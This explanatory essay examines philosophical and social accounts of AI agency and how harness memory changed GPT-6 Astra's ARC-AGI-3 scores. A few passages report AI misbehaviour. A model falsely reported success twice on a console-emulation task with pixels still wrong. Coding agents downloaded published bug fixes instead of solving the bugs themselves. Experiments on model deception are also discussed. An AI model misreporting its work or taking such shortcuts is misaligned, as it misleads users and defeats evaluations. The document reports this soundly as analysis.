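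They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person exploring with a stick can treat the stick as part of the explorer or as an object to explore. Similarly, an engineer could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which way of choosing actions counts as best.

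The source of an action depends on which variables someone includes. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what. They point out that the result depends on the variables in the diagram, and Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can appear under one reasonable choice of variables but not another.

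Goals present a different problem, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. In research on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour, an extreme case is a reward of zero for every outcome. No action is then better than any other, so this reward fits whatever the system does. To rule out empty goals, the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards or Dennett's requirement that a goal be useful for prediction.

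Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard used to judge it. A system with a fixed rule that assigns one output to each input adapts in the sense that its output changes with the input, but not in the sense that its rule changes.

The argument about adaptation is weaker than those about the boundary and the causal variables. It shows that the word has two meanings, and once observers agree on one, they have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, whether Pluto is a planet depends on a definition that astronomers adopted in 2006, but Pluto itself doesn't change with the definition. With the boundary and the causal variables, two people can agree on what all the words mean and still divide the same situation differently.

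An enactivist can also object to the stick example. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an individual is a network of processes that make one another possible, and a person's metabolism does not depend on the stick. The boundary would then come from how the system is organised. Abel and colleagues describe systems by their inputs and outputs, which leaves out this organisation. Abel and colleagues could reply that the modeller still decides which processes to include and over what period, and Barandiaran and colleagues concede something similar about interactional asymmetry. The reply is less convincing for a bacterium, whose membrane separates it from the water whether or not anyone models it.

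### Whether "relative" means "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", but once someone has fixed a boundary, a set of variables and a test for goals, whether a system passes, and so counts as an agent in that frame, is a matter of fact. Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train going at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct than the other, but anyone who measures from the train will get 1.

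Velocity has two further features that agency may lack. At everyday speeds, physicists can convert one figure into the other by adding the train's velocity. They also know which quantities stay the same in both frames, such as the length of the passenger's suitcase. Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another. They say they have yet to define frames mathematically or prove their thesis formally, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

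Until someone does this work, the frame-relative view still allows a good deal of agreement. A bacterium might count as an agent in every frame that predicts its behaviour well, and a rock in none. The choice of frame would then matter only for cases in between. People's purposes can also give them reasons to prefer one frame. Someone who decides which files the coding assistant may change has good reason to draw the boundary around the model and its harness, since the model alone cannot change files.

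The comparison also helps with the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, in which an agent gets its identity from an observer, who needs another observer to get hers, and so on. A frame is a set of choices, and nobody has to occupy it. The train moves at 30 metres per second relative to the station even when the station is empty. Likewise, Orseau and colleagues' observer is just a program that calculates probabilities.

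### Things that make a difference

Social scientists came to the subject by trying to explain how technology changes what people do together, and some of them found it unhelpful to assume from the start that only people act. The sociologist Bruno Latour, a founder of actor-network theory, counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, as Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* (2025). His examples include a hammer, a basket and a door closer. The door closer makes a difference because, without it, people would have to shut the door themselves or leave it open.

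On this definition, the coding assistant is an actor in the repair of the login page, and so are its notes file, the test suite and the error message. Many philosophers would object that a concept which covers door closers cannot separate agents from mechanisms. Actor-network theorists can accept this, because they introduced the concept to let researchers trace who and what affected an outcome without deciding in advance which contributors matter. The theory therefore offers no account of minimal agency, and calling the assistant an actor in Latour's sense means only that the outcome would have been different without it.

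In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio (2025) uses this approach to widen the discussion of language models. She objects that most writers look for agency in the properties of an individual and think of the models as immaterial. She draws attention to the materials and labour that go into them, the devices through which people encounter them, and their effects on human bodies. Her network of agents includes workers, technology companies and parts of the natural environment. This list is useful for working out whom a model benefits or harms, but one could make the same list by asking who and what contributes, without calling every contributor an agent.

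In 1994, the sociologist Monica Casper objected to actor-network theory on political grounds, arguing that describing things as agents may draw attention away from the people who have power over those things and should answer for them. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber developed a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2016. They treat autonomy as an effect of how people talk about, build and use machines, rather than as a capacity within the machine. These practices include joining people and machines together and marking the differences between them. If a military report describes a weapon as having "selected" its target, that wording attributes the choice to the machine, even though officers chose the area it would search and engineers chose which shapes would count as targets.

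Some weapons can operate for an hour without radio contact and others cannot, however anyone describes them. Suchman and Weber can accommodate this difference because the practices they mean are material as well as verbal, and include installing a radio link. Their argument is most useful for working out who made a decision, and less useful for explaining why two machines behave differently under the same supervision.

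### Agency as answerability

Timaite and Castelle take the social view furthest. They call the idea of agency as an individual property "incoherent" and say it makes no sense to claim that the agency of AI systems is increasing. They see agency as a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to other things, and that depends on being answerable to others. The same entity can therefore be an agent for one observer, or in one legal setting, and not in another.

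To compare definitions, they use a grid based on work by the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The grid has two parts, each with three elements. Flexibility is about determining behaviour and its results, and accountability is about how others interpret the behaviour and respond to it. The right-hand column below applies the elements to the login repair.

| Part | Element | Meaning | In the login repair |
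|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Control | Determining whether a behaviour occurs | The assistant's output determines which file the harness opens, though the programmer can interrupt |
| Flexibility | Composition | Designing behaviour to accomplish something | The assistant combines searches, edits and tests into a repair |
| Flexibility | Anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | The assistant would have to foresee, for example, that the programmer will object to a change |
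| Accountability | Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | The programmer can ask the assistant for reasons, but her customers will blame her |
| Accountability | Entitlement | Having a right to do something and to give reasons for it | The programmer has given the assistant permission to edit certain files |
| Accountability | Obligation | Having a duty to do something and to give reasons for it | The programmer expects a repair, but it is doubtful that she thinks the assistant owes her one |

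Several people and things can share these elements. In a self-driving car, for instance, the person behind the wheel, the software and the manufacturer each have some control, so people argue about who should answer for a crash.

Timaite and Castelle applied the grid to six definitions of "agent" from AI and robotics research published between 1993 and 1997. All six include control and composition, and none includes evaluation or entitlement. Only the definition by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi includes anticipation and some element of accountability. The element of accountability is that he expects agents to return favours. Timaite and Castelle chose these definitions as typical examples after a search that began with widely cited work, so the result does not show how common such omissions were.

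Timaite and Castelle's argument does not show that individual agency is incoherent either. They say that the definitions of the 1990s are incoherent *if* accountability is fundamental to agency, which an individualist denies. They have shown that the definitions leave accountability out. They also found that researchers disagreed about autonomy. The roboticist Tim Smithers held that an autonomous system has to steer itself in ways that originate within it, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did not mind who set the goal. This disagreement is a reason to define one's terms, but each definition could still be coherent.

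An individualist could accept the grid. Enfield allows that an individual can have the capacities that make up flexibility, and Butlin's or Dung's theory could be read as an account of those capacities. Only accountability requires other people. The individualist could therefore treat flexibility and accountability as two different things that people happen to call by the same name.

Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments on whether language models deceive people. In some of these, researchers instruct the model to "want" something it can get only by deception. Timaite and Castelle argue that this instruction already treats the model as something that can anticipate reactions and has a duty to obey, so the researchers unsurprisingly find an agent. Their criticism of the word "want" is fair. But an engineer can set a thermostat to 20 degrees without holding it to account, and what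 a model does after an instruction is still a fact about the model. The criticism also does not apply to experiments in which a model deceives without such an instruction.

### What people attribute to machines

If agency is a social standing, researchers can study it by finding out whom and what people treat as agents. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) define agency as a socially granted licence "to issue actions", which people acquire and monitor in their dealings with one another. They classify agents by the abilities others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks.

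Two of these sociologists, Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff, also ran an experiment with ChatGPT. According to Timaite and Castelle, a questionnaire afterwards showed that the chatbot had become an agent for some participants but not for others. This fits the idea that agency varies with the observer, but it fits less well with the idea of a licence, which normally comes from a community or an institution. If a chatbot's users are divided, proponents of the theory need to explain how many users, or which ones, can grant the licence.

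How people describe an AI can also differ from how they treat it. Anastasia Glawatzki and Paula Philine Jung studied how communication science and computer science students use ChatGPT. The University of Münster's *Qualitative Study on Usage Practices of ChatGPT published* reports that most of the students consciously described it as a tool or an assistant, but the way they used it suggested that they unconsciously treated it as a partner. A questionnaire would presumably record only how they described it. Since Anicker and colleagues place the licence in social practices, they have reason to give more weight to how the students treated it.

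In a larger survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities. On average, they placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, which in this line of research means the capacity to plan and act. The survey measured perceptions, which may change as more people use systems that work unaided for long periods.

Wording affects such attributions too. Some languages mark the doer grammatically. In Samoan, for example, "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists evidence of whom a speaker treats as an agent. English speakers can leave the doer out. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that presenting an AI system as the doer affects how people assign responsibility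 to the system and its makers. This supports the worry that companies could use talk of "agents" to deflect blame. It also suggests that attributions are a poor guide to what a system is, since rephrasing can change them without any change in the system.

### Being treated as an agent and being one

The main objection to the social view is that a whole society can be wrong about which beings are agents. The philosopher Steve Torrance contrasts realism with "social relationism" about consciousness and moral status. Realists hold that there are facts about which beings are conscious, whatever a society believes. The same distinction applies to agency. A storm does not become an agent because a village blames it for choosing its victims. Slave-owning societies denied many people the standing to make contracts or give evidence, but those people were still agents, and part of the injustice was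 that the law did not recognise this.

A defender of the social view can point out that some things are what they are because people treat them that way. A piece of paper is money because people accept it as money, and they cannot all be mistaken about that. Legal agency seems to work the same way. A person can sign a contract for a company because the law and the company authorize her to, and she loses that power when they withdraw the authorization. But minimal agency does not seem to depend on how others treat the agent, because a cat stalking a bird in an empty field is doing something even if no one will ever praise or blame it.

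The defender could also say that agency depends on how people *ought* to treat something, not on how they do. This handles the cases of the storm and slavery, but the defender must then explain why some treatment is right. The natural answer is that enslaved people can understand and respond to reasons and the storm cannot, which is a difference between the individuals themselves. Strasser (2024) suggests an intermediate position for language models. She calls conversations with them "quasi-social" because they rely on the human partner's social skills and attributions but are not entirely fictional or pointless. A user who answers a chatbot's question is responding to something the chatbot did produce, even if it is unclear what more to say about it.

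Timaite and Castelle propose asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame the system for a failure, whether they think it can answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. In 2025, they thought some of these questions sounded absurd. Blame seemed pointless because the models could not learn from it, and a model's explanation of an earlier output may have little to do with what produced that output. Blame is a little less pointless for today's coding assistants, which can save a complaint in their notes and work differently next time, but the question about presents sounds as strange as before.

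Timaite and Castelle's legal proposals do not require anyone to settle what an AI system is. They favour licensing AI agents, as California does with autonomous vehicles. The state has both granted and withdrawn permission for these vehicles to operate, and withdrawing it changed what they were allowed to do without any need to alter their software. Timaite and Castelle oppose making AI systems legal persons, because a company could then try to avoid liability by attributing its product's actions to the product itself.

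## What situated and relational accounts of knowledge imply

Several traditions in philosophy and social science hold that knowledge depends on social surroundings, and writers on AI often cite them together as if they made a single claim. Some hold that people produce knowledge from a particular position in society, others that knowing is taking part in a practice, and others that the meaning of a word depends on a community and its surroundings. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and they raise different questions about a language model.

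### Whose position a model speaks from

In her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", Donna Haraway criticised what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. A satellite photograph, for example, depends on which wavelengths engineers chose to record and where someone decided to point the camera, even though it may seem to show the ground simply as it is. Haraway thought that people become more objective by admitting where their view comes from, so that others can question it. She did not conclude that all accounts are equally good.

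The philosopher Sandra Harding, a leading defender of standpoint theory, added that some positions have advantages for some questions. An office cleaner sees much of how the managers work, while they may know almost nothing about her job, so research that starts from her working life may raise questions they would not think of. Harding held that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their situation, usually with others, and that belonging to a group is not enough.

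A chatbot's answers can reflect the values of particular cultures, even when its tone is neutral. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories, using ten questions about values such as trust in other people and the importance of God. All five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models to answer as a person from a particular country brought the three later models' answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, depending on the model.

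These figures may not hold for the models of 2026, but one likely cause of the pattern remains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* explains that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. This puts people who wrote little of the training text at a disadvantage.

The survey shows whose views the models reproduce, but it doesn't show that the models have a standpoint, which would require reflecting on their situation. A road atlas that covers rich districts in more detail than poor ones is biased without any such reflection. It is also less clear that a model's original answers were its own opinions when a one-sentence instruction in the prompt changes them. By contrast, a woman in Oslo who guesses how someone in Amman would answer still lives in Oslo and acts on her own opinions.

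### Taking part in a practice

For her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had tried to make the system work out what a user was planning and display the right instruction. Suchman filmed pairs of people using it for the first time, then compared what they said and did with what the machine could detect, which was little more than the buttons they pressed and the state of its own parts. After users made a mistake, the machine could therefore display an instruction that fitted its records but not what they had done, and they would take the new instruction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

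Suchman concluded that plans are resources people use when they act, but do not determine in advance what people do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once she is on the water she has to respond to the current.

The coding assistant has access to much more of its situation than the photocopier did, including the shop's files and error messages. But it has no information about the programmer's alarmed expression or the customers telephoning her unless someone puts this into words. Engineers can reduce this limitation by adding sources of information, but that leaves open whether a system with enough information would be taking part in the work.

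In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described learning as gradually becoming a participant in a community. Apprentice tailors in Liberia started with finishing tasks such as sewing on buttons, and only later learned to cut the cloth. As their skills grew, they also gained a recognised place in the trade. The coding assistant does some jobs that a team might give a new programmer, but repairing code doesn't change its weights, and the provider may replace the model next year with one trained elsewhere. Its notes file can record the team's habits, but this gives it only a small part of what an apprentice gains.

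The sociologist Harry Collins argued that texts alone cannot pass on everything a practitioner knows. In a 1974 study of physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, he found that no laboratory had succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins later argued that some knowledge, including fluency in a language, belongs to a society, and that people keep this knowledge up to date by living in it. He expected machines without this social embedding to fall short.

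Language models became fluent by learning from text, which is awkward for Collins, although his own work helps explain it. He distinguished the ability to practise a science from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and two took Collins for the physicist. He had learned to talk this way through years of conversation with physicists, who could correct him. Language models show that a system can acquire much of this fluency from text. Their weights do not keep up with changes in how people speak after training, although a harness can add recent documents to the input.

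People also use the models' words in their own conversations. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this does not make the models participants. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others may ask them to justify. In Fenoglio's view, only people judge whether a model's outputs are correct, decide what to do with them and answer for the results. If the programmer repeats the assistant's explanation to her customers, she, not the assistant, has to defend it.

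Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, because standing in a practice is a position among people, which no test of behaviour can detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. His argument shows that being used in a practice is not enough to have standing in it, just as a ruler does not become a member of the carpentry trade because carpenters use it.

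### Whether a model's words refer

A word refers when it stands for something, as "Paris" stands for a city. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020 defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained only on text seems to have only form, so one might conclude that its words do not refer to anything.

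Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the training text has a history that connects it to the world. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. The description fits only Gödel, but when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the tracks would not be about anyone.

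This argument relies on externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both believe the same things about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also noted that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they rely on others who know the difference.

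Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up with the same body and experiences in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, and it would have been true. The dependence is constitutive, because the community's usage is part of what makes his belief the belief it is, but he is an agent in either community.

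Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if a language model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, its words refer to things even if it has no experience of them. They think the ordinary way people converse with chatbots is some evidence of membership, but leave the question open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism still requires intentions. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

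Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they say it can be implicit, since young children refer to things successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. They admit that settling whether a model has even an implicit intention would take much work in the philosophy of mind. If reference requires an intention, researchers have to show that a model has intentions before they can treat its words as evidence that it is an agent.

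They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would presumably accept that his words refer to things outside. The example shows that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it, but it may be persuasive partly because Izzy is a person who wants to get out.

Even if a model's words refer, the model itself may not be referring to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the two questions and discuss only whether the words refer. A road sign that reads "Paris 20 km" contains a word that refers to Paris, but nobody thinks the sign is telling drivers the distance in the way a passer-by might. A model's words could therefore inherit their reference from human usage whether or not the model is an agent.

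### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing and libraries, are ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. On this view, a language model is more like a road sign than a passer-by giving directions. The models also reorganise this information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A market price, for instance, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. It leaves out most of the detail, but people can act on it without understanding how the goods were made. A language model also loses detail when it condenses a huge body of text, but it lets people do new things with that text, such as turning a plain argument into flowery prose.

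On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote such letters and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training, although it seems to her that she is dealing only with a machine. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by two members of the same group, adds that researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace some outputs to particular sources.

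Farrell and colleagues point out that people have long described markets and states as if they were agents, and they think people are making the same mistake about language models. Shalizi (2025), one of those colleagues, says in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and do not even have goals in the way a thermostat does. He argues that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

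Shalizi's claim about goals is plausible for a model that only continues text. It is harder to accept for the coding assistant, which can keep changing the code until the tests pass. This resembles pursuing a goal at least as much as a thermostat's behavior does.

The comparison with libraries also does not show that large models are not agents, because an agent can transmit culture too. A village storyteller, for example, is an agent who passes on what earlier generations made. Farrell and colleagues give a separate reason for denying that the models are agents. Humans and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them in the light of evidence and form new goals, and Farrell and colleagues say that large models do not, although they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not. This reason concerns what the individual system can do, so someone could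 accept it without accepting any claim about culture.

### Learning without human examples

Some AI systems have learned without human examples, although language models' abilities should come from such examples if the models only reorganise what people have written. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and random moves, and studied no human games. In a 1,000-game chess match reported in 2018, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, 155 times, lost 6 games and drew the rest.

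AlphaZero played board games, which have exact rules and clear results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using a related approach with a language model, R1-Zero. It started with a model already trained to predict text, then trained it by reinforcement learning without showing it worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fixed rules determined the reward. One checked whether the final answer was right, for example by comparing it with a known answer or running the code, and another checked the format.

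The method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If 4 out of 16 are correct, training makes the steps in those 4 more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model's most common answer across many attempts was used. During training, the model also began to reconsider its earlier steps.

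R1-Zero still learned from problems from outside. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent its own problems. Each problem uses a small computer program, an input and the resulting output. One program might double every number in a list, so that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4]. The model hides one of the three parts, then tries to work out the output, an input that would give that output, or the program itself. Software that runs Python code checks the answer.

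The model also gets a reward for proposing useful problems. If *s* is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, then:

reward for proposing = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

If 2 out of 8 attempts succeed, *s* is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. If 7 succeed, the reward is 0.125, and if the model always or never solves a problem, the reward is zero. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the model solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

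Two models trained in this way practised only on code problems, but improved on mathematics by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Comparable models that practised on coding problems supplied by people improved by only 0.65 points.

In an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, the economist Tyler Cowen raised reasoning models as an objection to Gopnik's view. She answered that these models work like the others, by finding and reproducing patterns in the web's many examples of people solving problems step by step.

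This describes R1-Zero's starting point well, but it doesn't explain the rise from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, because the model was given no new worked solutions in between. It improved by learning which of its own attempts had passed the check. Gopnik could reply that a reward can only strengthen steps the model already takes occasionally, and that it first learned those steps from people. That is true at the start of training, but every update changes what the model tries next, so later attempts depend increasingly on the results of earlier ones. AlphaZero shows that such a process can work without human examples where the rules are exact.

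Gopnik also said she would be impressed if AI systems designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Cowen replied that they already do this in biology. This is a test of originality, not agency. Gopnik calls a kitten a genuinely intelligent agent, although its owners learn nothing new about the world from its experiments.

Human choices still shape all three systems:

| System | What people supplied | What the system produced |
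|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game, what counts as winning and the learning method | The games it learned from |
| R1-Zero | The text for its first training, a set of problems, the answer format and the rules for the reward | Its attempts at the problems |
| Absolute Zero's system | The text for its first training, three types of problem, the software that checks answers and both rewards | The problems and its attempts at them |

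The details of this human contribution are not always public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the sources of the problems used to train R1-Zero are unknown. People intervened again after that training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built its successor, R1, using thousands of examples written in a more conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company later trained R1 on human preferences too.

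In such training, people influence what the system learns more through the checks they write than through examples of how to do the task. These checks also reflect the position of the people who write them. Suppose someone trains a coding assistant to repair login pages and tests the repairs only with passwords made of unaccented letters. A repair that locks out every customer with an "é" in her password would pass and earn the full reward. The fault would come from what the test writer happened to think of, rather than from an example the assistant copied. Harding wanted researchers to look for this kind of assumption in their own work.

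### Why situatedness is not enough

If all knowledge is situated, then so are a physicist's knowledge and whatever a language model has in place of knowledge. Situatedness therefore cannot explain why the physicist would be an agent and the model a tool. The laser builders needed contact with other laboratories, and Luke needs a community for his word to refer to Peano, but nobody doubts that they are agents. Anyone who argues that a model is a mere tool because it depends on human practices has to identify something that people have and the model lacks. Arguing that a model is an agent because it is part of human practices also requires a further premise, since rulers and road signs are part of those practices and are not agents.

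Enactivists supply the premise that an agent's continued existence depends on what it does. Farrell and colleagues supply one about exploring the world and forming new goals. Lave and Wenger's work suggests a third, that an agent changes as it takes on a larger role in a community. A system can meet this last condition to a greater or lesser degree, and one that kept learning from the people it worked with would meet it better than today's coding assistant. But a solitary wild cat would not meet it, so it cannot be a condition of minimal agency.

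Fenoglio supplies a premise about answerability. Haraway had already connected answerability with situated knowledge, writing that recognising one's position lets one become "answerable for what we learn how to see". Fenoglio's premise explains why a programmer who repeats a false claim has done something wrong in a way that a library holding a false book has not. It also excludes the cat, so it is better suited to the more demanding kind of agency involved in making claims and promises than to agency in general.

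Answerability may in turn depend on having something at stake. Fenoglio says that taking on a commitment means being open to sanctions and bearing the consequences when others withdraw one's entitlements. The programmer can withdraw the coding assistant's permission to edit files, which limits what it can do. But losing the permission would presumably have to matter to the assistant to be a sanction rather than just a change of settings. Nothing about the assistant's place in human conversation shows that it does matter to it.

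## How performance changes with tools and surrounding software

Researchers can test how much a coding assistant depends on its harness, the software around the model, by running the same model in two harnesses and comparing their scores on the same tasks. In 2026, the results of such comparisons have ranged from no detectable difference to a gain of more than 30 percentage points.

### Five kinds of extension

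Barandiaran and Almendros list five things engineers add to a language model to make it more like an agent: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and other agents to work with.

The notes file is one form of memory, but the harness also has to manage the text of the current session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long repair can exceed that limit. Many harnesses then replace the older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which compaction reduced 1,450 messages to three. The summary kept the measurements made so far, the approaches the model had rejected and where to resume. In the login repair, a summary might record that the database works and that the fault is in how the page compares passwords.

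The harness adds planning by prompting the model to write out its steps before it starts. For example, the steps might be to reproduce the fault, find the code that checks passwords, change it and run the tests. The plan then becomes part of the model's input, so later outputs can follow it. Some designs have the model write several plans and compare them.

For self-evaluation, the harness prompts the model to check its own work for mistakes. For example, the assistant might have to confirm that the login page still rejects wrong passwords before it finishes. Such reminders may achieve little if the check itself is faulty. In one task that Li and colleagues studied, the model had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared the wrong frames, found no difference and reported success. After a reminder to check every requirement, it repeated the comparison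 and reported success again, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros note that developers now often train planning and self-evaluation into the model itself.

Tools let the assistant search the shop's code, edit files and run the tests. They can also change what a task measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first let coding agents use the internet while fixing bugs in public software. The agent downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

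Finally, a harness can run several instances together. One might search the shop's code while another reads the error logs and a third reviews the proposed edit. Each has its own context window, so no single instance has to process everything.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A recent test of one model in two harnesses shows how much memory can matter. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on a chosen square. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which is an easy tutorial.

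The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that the system solved 60 per cent of the games. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. People can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also compacts long conversations and preserves the model's hidden reasoning (the text it produces before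 an answer) from one request to the next.

OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

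ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

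The two published scores come from different settings, but the Provider Adapter also did much better at every matched setting. It cost less too, at about $18,800 for the best run compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. This suggests that preserved reasoning is not the whole explanation, since there should be little or none to preserve with reasoning switched off. The handling of the rest of the conversation probably matters too.

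ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the other harness, the Provider Adapter, to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score. It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

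OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure when it launched Astra and said the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. In its July article, it had recommended testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but its argument is reasonable. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions.

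Neither score measures the model alone, because the model cannot play without a harness. The Provider Adapter adds memory if the Standard harness is the baseline, but if the baseline is OpenAI's products, the Standard harness removes it. That memory is a record of the model's own play and reasoning, and it contains no hints from people about how to win.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, handling combat, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

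### Reading a two-by-two table

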